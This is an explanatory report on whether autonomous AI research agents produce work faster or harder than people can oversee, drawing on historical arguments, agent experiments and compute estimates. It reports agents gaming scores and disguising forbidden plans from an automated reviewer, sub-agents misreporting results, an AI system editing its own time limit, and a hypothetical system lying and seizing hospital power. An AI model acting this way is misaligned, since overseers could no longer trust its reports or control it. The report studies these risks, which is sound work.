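# Risks from autonomous AI research agents whose tools and products people cannot fully understand or oversee

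## The concern and where it comes from

An AI research agent is a computer system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments or writes code, and reports results with little or no human direction. Its output, called an AI-made design in this report, may be a program, a circuit, a molecule, a proof, a laboratory method or a machine. The concern is that such agents could produce designs that no person fully understands, in greater numbers than people can check, and that some of these designs could serve as weapons. Parts of this concern date from around 1960, before any research agent existed.

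*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) sorts the AI systems that scientists use into four groups. Specialised systems do one job, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the structure of proteins. Assistants search literature or draft code when a researcher asks. Scientific agents break a large objective into smaller ones and carry out long stretches of work, often by dividing it among several sub-agents. Hybrid systems add robotic equipment to run physical experiments. Only the last two groups count as research agents, and they are a minority of the systems scientists use. Jedlička places assistants and agents on a continuum with no sharp boundary, and the agents in the typology, including Google's Co-Scientist, still work under expert supervision.

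Understanding a design means being able to explain how it works and how it fails, and to predict how it will behave in new conditions. A chemist who knows only that a catalyst works does not understand it in this sense.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in the context of AI research and development, but the definition isn't specific to that field. An organisation has oversight of a research process to the extent that it understands the process and uses that understanding to control its outputs, for instance by reviewing them for errors. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise, reviewers' hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight people actually achieve.

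An organisation may check less of its agents' work than it has the capacity to check. Suppose a laboratory's agents finish 1,000 experiments a week that need checking. The staff could check 500, but with a deadline near they check only 200. That leaves a gap of 800 experiments, 300 of which the staff could have checked. Real oversight can't be reduced to a count like this. Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in the demand for oversight, not its absolute level, because organisations disagree about how much productivity they would give up for safety.

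### The argument and its four premises

The concern is easier to judge once it stands as an argument:

1. A research agent can work without pause.
2. Some of its products will exceed human understanding.
3. Very many agents can run at once.
4. Some of the products can serve as weapons.

The conclusion is that research by autonomous AI agents will eventually produce a weapon, or the means to make one, that nobody understood or even looked at beforehand.

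To work without pause, an agent has to choose its next question based on its last result, obtain data or equipment, and catch enough of its own mistakes that errors don't compound over a week of working alone. Chan and colleagues think that copies of automated AI researchers could work around the clock, much faster than people, for as long as computing power is available. They also call the evidence for such scenarios limited, and say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow progress. Outside software, research also has to wait for physical processes, such as the growth of a cell culture, that an agent can't speed up by working continuously.

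The argument needs only a weak form of the premise about understanding, which is that nobody understands the product by the time somebody puts it to use. It does not need the strong form, that no person could ever understand the product however long they studied it. AI models arguably meet the weak condition already. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination for the people responsible for AI-assisted research, but would not require them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since that would go beyond what the industry knows about deep learning. Not understanding how a product works is a reason for care, but it does not show that the product is dangerous, and companies have sold such models for years, mostly without disaster.

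Running very many agents takes computing power and money for each copy. Also, their number matters only if the copies pursue different ideas and their output grows faster than people's capacity to review it.

A product can serve as a weapon if it does serious harm, somebody is able to build or run it, and somebody either wants the harm or causes it by accident. Software meets the second condition with little effort, whereas a molecule or a machine still needs materials, equipment and skilled people. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that finds software vulnerabilities, which is called dual-use because it helps both those who defend a network and those who attack it.

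Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. There might be no overlap between the products people cannot understand and the dangerous ones, for example if the former are all harmless proofs and the latter all involve familiar chemistry. A large number of products makes an overlap more likely but does not guarantee one. The argument also depends on the assumptions that no check short of full understanding would reveal the danger, and that people would use or release the product without that understanding. It can also lead readers to overlook the risk from products people do understand, such as a weapon whose maker knows exactly how it works.

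### Wiener, Good and Schmidt

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) stated the weak form of the premise about understanding, which is that people may understand a machine too late. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He allowed that people might, in principle, eventually comprehend every element of a machine's behaviour. But if they understand it only long after the machine has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to prevent anything, so understanding has to keep pace with performance. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch does little for such an operator, because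 "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener also imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and then controls real weapons. If the rules of the game scored the wrong things, the machine could win on points even if the country did not survive.

The idea of machines that take over research comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the better-known version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such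 a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step is nearly true by definition, but how fast and how far the improvement would go are open questions. Good's forecast was wrong, since he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. His condition that the machine be docile has held up better. It makes human control depend on what the machine tells people about itself. Yet in the same paper's abstract, Good wrote of the later machines, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People who cannot follow those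 principles are badly placed to check the machine's advice on how to control it. Good still supported the project, and the abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's passage concerns one machine and its successors. In a series of interviews in 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described a scenario that also involves weapons and large numbers of agents. In Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he told Nathan Gardels about an agent that reads all of chemistry, forms hypotheses, tests them in a laboratory and adds the results to what it knows. He expected millions of agents, thought they would start to work together, and said some people expect them to develop their own language. At that point, he said, people would no longer understand what the models were doing and should perhaps "pull the plug". He expected this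 within five years.

By the end of 2024 Schmidt had made his warning more specific. On CNN (2024) he named three trigger points: a system begins to learn on its own, agents begin to talk in languages that people cannot read, or a system copies itself without permission. In December he told ABC News that the instruction to "learn everything and do everything" marks a dangerous point, and that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it can improve itself (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). When the interviewer asked whether such a powerful system might resist, Schmidt answered that "in theory" somebody had better have a hand on the plug, according to Quartz. Wiener's difficulty remains, because that person still has to know when to pull it.

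An instruction to learn can be dangerous if it sets no stopping point and rules out no means, because harm can follow as a by-product. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from a talk Schmidt gave at Harvard. A malicious person tells a computer to learn everything and to try hard. The computer works through French, science and politics, reaches electricity, finds that it needs more of it, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. In the version Schmidt gave CNN, nobody issues the instruction. A system built around curiosity and the pursuit of power adopts learning everything as its own objective and lies about what it does. Restricting who may give orders to an agent would help against the malicious person but not against a goal the system chose itself. Schmidt said on the same CNN programme that evil people worried him much more than killer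 robots.

The private language and incomprehensible products are separate problems, though they often occur together. Agents could exchange unreadable messages and deliver a bridge design that any engineer can follow, or write to one another in plain English and deliver a proof that no mathematician can understand. Unreadable messages still damage oversight as Chan and colleagues define it, because that definition concerns the research process.

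Schmidt also told Noema that he expected the United States and China each to end up with a few extremely powerful computers capable of autonomous invention, kept in army bases with their own nuclear power and guarded by barbed wire and machine guns. Such security would limit who can use the machines but would not help anyone understand what they invent. In the same interview, he described an accident in which a runaway agent gains access to a weapon and launches it, believing that it is playing a game. This resembles Wiener's war-game example and involves a weapon that already exists. On ABC, he said that faster invention would bring new drugs, but also harms such as new weapons and cyberattacks.

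Schmidt's statements were forecasts made in interviews, with no experiment behind them, so they are not evidence. He was also not asking for a halt. In PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), he predicted that AI-networked drones would fight future wars and wanted American development to go ahead as quickly as possible.

### Too hard to understand, or too much to read

Schmidt told Noema that monitoring would be too hard for people alone and that AI would end up checking AI. People can fail at monitoring for two reasons, which discussions of the subject often conflate. A product may be too difficult to understand, such as a three-page proof that rests on mathematics no reader knows. Or there may be too much to review. A competent programmer could follow any part of a hundred thousand lines of ordinary code but could not read all of it in a few days. Extra reviewers help with the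 code but may not help with the proof.

In Chan and colleagues' terms, difficulty lowers oversight capacity and volume raises oversight demand, so either alone can widen the gap between them. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight "long before" AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. Such company figures and staff remarks show that people have stopped reading much of the output, but not when, or whether, it will exceed experts' understanding. It is plausible that volume will become a problem first in code, because agents can produce more work of ordinary quality than reviewers can check. In mathematics, a single result that experts cannot understand could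 reverse that order.

A large volume of code can also become difficult to check. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers who stop reading the code lose the detailed knowledge they would need to find an error in it.

Automation could also narrow the gap, and Chan and colleagues list several ways. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, managers can monitor them more continuously than any human employee would accept, and researchers whom agents relieve of routine work could spend the time on review. They might instead spend it on making AI more capable, as Chan and colleagues also note. AI reviewers are the most direct way to handle the volume of work. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), AI judges can cover vastly more actions than people can, but they are less accurate than more resource-intensive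 oversight and typically weaker than the system they judge. That weakness matters more as the work gets harder. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research by Kenton and colleagues in which weak AI judges could supervise stronger models in some conditions, but the method broke down when the difference in ability grew too large.

Researchers call this field of work scalable oversight, and its definition has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 wording fits work that is too plentiful for people to check, while the 2022 wording fits work that is too difficult.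 *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, includes both the difficulty of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Bowman and colleagues also ran a small experiment relevant to both problems. To test difficulty, some participants answered specialised exam questions outside their knowledge; for volume, others had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants who could question an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The results come from four people per task and 100 questions, with the answers known in advance. Four years later, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and knew of no research on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes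 of AI output.

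## Judging what research agents can do without people

A research project involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it, judging the result, and changing the plan if it isn't working. In tests from the second half of 2026, agents ran computational experiments with almost no help. They did much worse at judging what the results meant and at replacing a bad plan, except where a computer program scored each attempt.

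### How researchers test the agents

The first AI systems to write whole papers drew attention because reviewers accepted some of their work. The Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that one of the system's papers later passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), conference reviewers also accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, though people had contributed to them to varying degrees.

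Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why an acceptance is weak evidence. One of the AI Scientist's three manuscripts scored above the threshold at a workshop of the conference. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that get in. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

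Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main research question from a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The team ran two on papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data entering a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

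Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the model, additional credit for graphics processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could hand work to sub-agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the original deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not otherwise intervene. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the other paper got a 1. The human reviewers found a few minor results interesting and praised the literature review.

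Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. However, a repeat of the second case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, reproduced nearly all of the failures. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI research. The result therefore applies to models from mid-2026, but perhaps not to the best ones.

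A much larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026, according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier gives the fullest summary in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server, exchanged around 9,500 messages in chat rooms they created, and wrote 936 studies, all computational, with code and data. People set the topics, hardware and budgets, and were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. It is uncertain whether they did, because the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, as Soha points out in *Gần 1.000 tác nhân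 AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

### Choosing the question

People chose the topic in both experiments, so neither shows that an agent can decide what is worth studying. Within a topic, the agents' first ideas were respectable. Both reviewers in the shadow evaluations thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem.

In the larger experiment, the agents tended to pick familiar themes and small variations on existing tests. Their most popular subject was continual learning, the problem of getting a model to learn new things without losing old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on this subject with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted. According to Maier, 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Proposed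 fixes that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers but only 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and did nothing further.

That comparison favours the people because conference reviewers had already filtered the human papers, probably with a preference for new methods, while the agents' papers were unfiltered. In a fairer comparison with 202 human preprints from the same months, two AI judges gave the human papers 7.45 out of 10 for novelty and the agents' papers 7.05. This gap is much smaller, but relying on AI judges is also a problem.

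*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Older models, which answer without reasoning first, produced similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that some effect does not exist) unless asked, whereas people do so more readily. The scientists also gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, so their ratings may undervalue unusual ideas, whether from a machine or a colleague.

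### Designing and running the experiment

Poor experimental design was a major reason the agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. They tested good hypotheses on small datasets, many of them synthetic or picked by hand, and dropped a hypothesis when the test found no effect, even though tests that small can easily miss a real one. Because each agent began with its most ambitious idea, dropping hypotheses this way pushed it towards its weakest. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the problem in trial runs and told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but this didn't help. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration, got some positive results from the first of three methods, and stopped after five hours.

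The agents were far better at running the experiments. They repaired faulty computing environments, managed rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and fetched reviews by email. They overcame every technical obstacle except the one software bug. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators to predict whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports worse results from an earlier six-agent system built on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four research ideas it attempted failed during implementation or evaluation.

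Some evidence also comes from physical laboratories. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes specialised agents that carried out a calibration study on quantum hardware, from choosing the question to assessing the experiment. The agents could reject one another's work, and a separate safety agent had to approve each plan before an experiment started. One calibration study is weak evidence of what agents can do in chemistry or biology, where people may have to handle the materials.

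Two other failures in the shadow evaluations matter for research without pause. The agents paced themselves badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline even though its own reviewer had just rejected the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up the same $3,000 credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The first two agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged rules about exploration time early in the run but later ignored them, and both exceeded the paper's length limit. Breaking these rules was harmless, but agents could also lose track of a safety rule given at the start of a week-long run.

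### Judging the result

In the 936-agent experiment, the agents checked one another's work well when they ran the code and badly when they only read the paper. One laboratory founded a journal in which agents served as authors, editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Maier reports that referees who read only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor who received the objection therefore learned almost nothing about whether the flaw was still there. This happened partly because the corrected papers described the limitation, and the referees could not tell an admitted weakness from a hidden one.

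A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. About half of the criticisms that referees had called major (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120), so the referees' labels were a poor guide to which criticisms mattered. When an agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions, it found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, the program meant to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key.

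Agents could also confirm a paper's numbers, and they reproduced every headline finding they tested by recalculating it from saved output files. They were much less reliable at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer in the shadow evaluations, criticized an agent for the same faulty inference. It had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

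There are good reasons to doubt that agents' research is more rigorous than people's, even though AI judges rated it higher. In the comparison with human preprints, the two judges, both Gemini models, scored the agents' papers at 9.02 for experimental rigour against 7.00 for the human ones, and at 9.32 against 7.23 for how well the claims fitted the evidence. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly reported that the agents' research was more rigorous. But the whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The agents' own journal also found exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 9.32. Ahmad and colleagues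 tried 21 configurations of AI judges that read only text, and every one failed a basic check that used text with scrambled words. Evans likewise found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with experts, although a model trained on the scientists' ratings did better.

In the shadow evaluations, the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both the same weight. The agents also trusted the most lenient reviewer too much. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

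None of this involved much dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. Honest mistakes may be harder to oversee. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, can fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks have no clear measure of success, so a result can look convincing and still contain an error that both people and agents miss. The developers would then wrongly believe a system was safe and release it.

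### Changing course

Agents are willing to withdraw a claim. In the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. After the agent editor warned about faulty code, one author took 100 seconds to audit its own submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

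Replacing a failed plan is a different skill, and neither agent in the shadow evaluations managed it. The one working on the detector considered six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours, and then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. When reviewers criticised the basis of a paper, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats. They could have started a new sub-agent with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but rarely did. The design of the test may be partly responsible, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement, or an inability to let go of an early belief.

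### Success when a program keeps score

The same model looked much more capable in an experiment where each attempt received a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that correct faults in smaller language models. They tested ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel and could see one another's results.

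For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that fails to improve the score on one of the tests therefore gets zero overall, however well it does on the rest.

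For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. A better indication of the agents' autonomy is that they did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

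These agents also changed course, switching to another type of training on two of the faults once it scored better. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents on the same model stick with failing plans, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that agents with a score can see within the hour that an approach is not working. The next section covers how much such feedback speeds up research.

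Before the agents began, people chose the faults, selected and validated the tests, wrote the rules and hid the final test. When the agents worked against only one test, their methods did not carry over to others. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. The monitor may have missed other cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued reward harder could manipulate the scoring itself.

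They also tried something closer to recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence than the results of the hidden tests in the main experiment.

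Research problems can be hard for AI systems even when a computer can check the answers. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Each model gets one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026), so a larger budget might produce more solutions. Epoch AI's list of solved problems had grown to 17 by late October, but it includes solutions that people found without AI.

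Testing agents on a fixed set of problems makes it possible to count their failures, which most announcements leave out. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, or under 3%, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). OpenAI announced in October that it had solved at least 372 problems from a set of 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), but it did not say which ones its agents had failed to solve.

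AI companies also publish measures of their own automation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims are self-reported. They may be good evidence that agents do more of the work than before, but they don't measure what agents can do without people, because both definitions include human supervision or direction.

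Nobody knows how much of AI development is work that a program can score. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of Kirgis's team write that they expect quick progress on scorable work, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress.

### A test for unattended research

For each stage of a proposed project, a reviewer can ask whether an agent has done that stage in similar work without a person stepping in. The reviewer can also ask whether the agent learns that it has succeeded from a program's score or from somebody's judgement.

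Suppose a company wants agents to spend a month searching for an enzyme that breaks down a plastic. The company has chosen the goal, so the agents don't need to. If robots can run the experiments and an instrument measures how fast the plastic breaks down, the agents can probably design variants, test them and abandon the failures unattended, because they can use the measurements to correct their mistakes. The measurements don't show whether the enzyme would be safe in a river. Agents could write an assessment of that, but they have done worst at judgements that aren't scored, so a person should review the assessment before anyone uses the enzyme.

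If a stage does rely on a score, evaluators should examine that score next. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including systems that satisfied an objective as written but missed its purpose. A company should be able to say how many attempts failed and whether the best design passed a test that the agents never saw. The agents should also be unable to change the score or the limits on their work. In 2024, The AI Scientist edited its own time limit. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents' access to the hidden test, so its secrecy did not depend on the agents' good behaviour.

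## Estimating what very many agents would add

Kirgis and colleagues tested their agents one at a time, and Ahmad and colleagues ran 936, but the concern is about millions of agents. A company's computing power limits how many agents it can run, but running more of them matters only if each extra agent adds something to what the others have already done.

### From computing power to a number of agents

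The number of agents a company can run is its available computing power divided by what one agent uses. Researchers often count both in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the calculation for OpenAI. They estimate that the company's chips for running models can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stands in for one researcher's working day:

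10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI, which used it for tasks that AI systems can already do. Chan, Winter and colleagues extend it to future agents as good as top human researchers and assume that these agents would need no more computing power to run than today's models. If better agents have to think for ten times as long, the estimate falls to a tenth. The calculation also counts all the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that now serve customers, as available for research.

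Spending in the shadow evaluations suggests the estimate of 20 million agents is too high. Each Claude agent used less than half of its $3,000 credit over about six days, or under $250 a day, while GPT-5.6 Sol used about $1,400 a day. At $250 a day each, 20 million agents would cost $5 billion a day. The comparison is rough because a company presumably runs its own model for less than customers pay, and these agents also ran sub-agents. Still, open-ended research may use far more than 500,000 tokens per agent per day.

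Anthropic reports that roughly 30,000 agents run at once on one of its internal platforms, or one for every 670 in the OpenAI estimate. Anthropic's figure counts the agents running on a single platform, whatever they are doing, while the OpenAI figure counts the researcher-days that a company's chips could supply. A fast agent that works through the night may do several researcher-days of work in a day, while an agent waiting for a test to finish does almost none.

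### Why a million agents don't do a million times the work

Economists often describe the effect of adding researchers with a power:

effective effort = N^λ

Here N is the number of agents working at the same time, and λ (lambda) measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, a million agents achieve a million times as much as one. If λ is 0.5, they achieve only 1,000 times as much as one, and doubling the total takes four times as many agents. The table uses illustrative values, not measurements, to show how much the total depends on λ.

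| Agents running | Effective effort if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 173 | 2,280 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 million |
| 20 million | 4,470 | 299,000 | 20 million |

Going from 30,000 agents to 20 million multiplies their number by 667. With λ at 0.5, it multiplies their effort by only 26.

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's ideas and spend time coordinating, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. In the standard economic model of research, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), this effect keeps λ at or below 1. But Chan, Winter and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. Taken literally, this would mean that a million agents contribute about 250 million times as much as one agent.

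Problems with the historical data are a more likely explanation for that result than any real advantage of having many researchers. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Neither paper measures λ for copies of an AI agent, so it makes sense to try several values in any estimate that needs one.

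Copies of one model could well have a lower λ than the same number of people, because they tend to think of the same things. Many of the 936 agents worked on one popular subject, and copies may also share mistakes. Telling agents to pursue different approaches or letting them see one another's results might help.

### What more agents can't speed up

Agents also need resources to test their ideas, which in AI research means mostly computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a company that fills its data centres with agents may have too few chips left to test their ideas.

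In much of science, hypotheses have to be tested physically. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as hypotheses come to take almost no effort to produce, the backlog will shift to laboratory experiments. AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but people still have to make the crystals and measure them. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing drugs has roughly doubled every nine years, despite great advances in computational design. After an agent proposes a molecule, development can take a decade, and clinical trials need human volunteers.

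These limits can change. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude, and laboratory robots may lower other costs. Simulations can also help researchers discard bad ideas before they reach the laboratory. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that simulations are often crude and that agents are good at exploiting their flaws. They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the result. Some delays, such as those from clinical trials, exist to protect people, so they slow a careful developer more than a reckless one.

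Waiting limits the total speed-up even when everything else becomes almost instantaneous. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In this formula, p is the share of a project's time that agents can shorten and s is how many times faster they make that share. Suppose a search for an enzyme takes ten weeks, four of them spent growing cells. If agents do the other six weeks' work a thousand times faster, the whole project goes only 2.5 times as fast. A million more agents would barely change that figure, although they could run many such projects side by side if there were enough laboratories.

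### Agents that improve agents

The estimates so far are for agents that stay the same. But agents that do AI research can also make successors that are more capable or need less computing power. If each agent needs less computing power, more of them can run on the same chips and do more research. This is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues quantify. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on software because improved software can be used for further research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

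In their model, A is the quality of AI software, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. They assume that AI does all the research, and that when A doubles, the effective number of researchers doubles too. The growth rate of A is then

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

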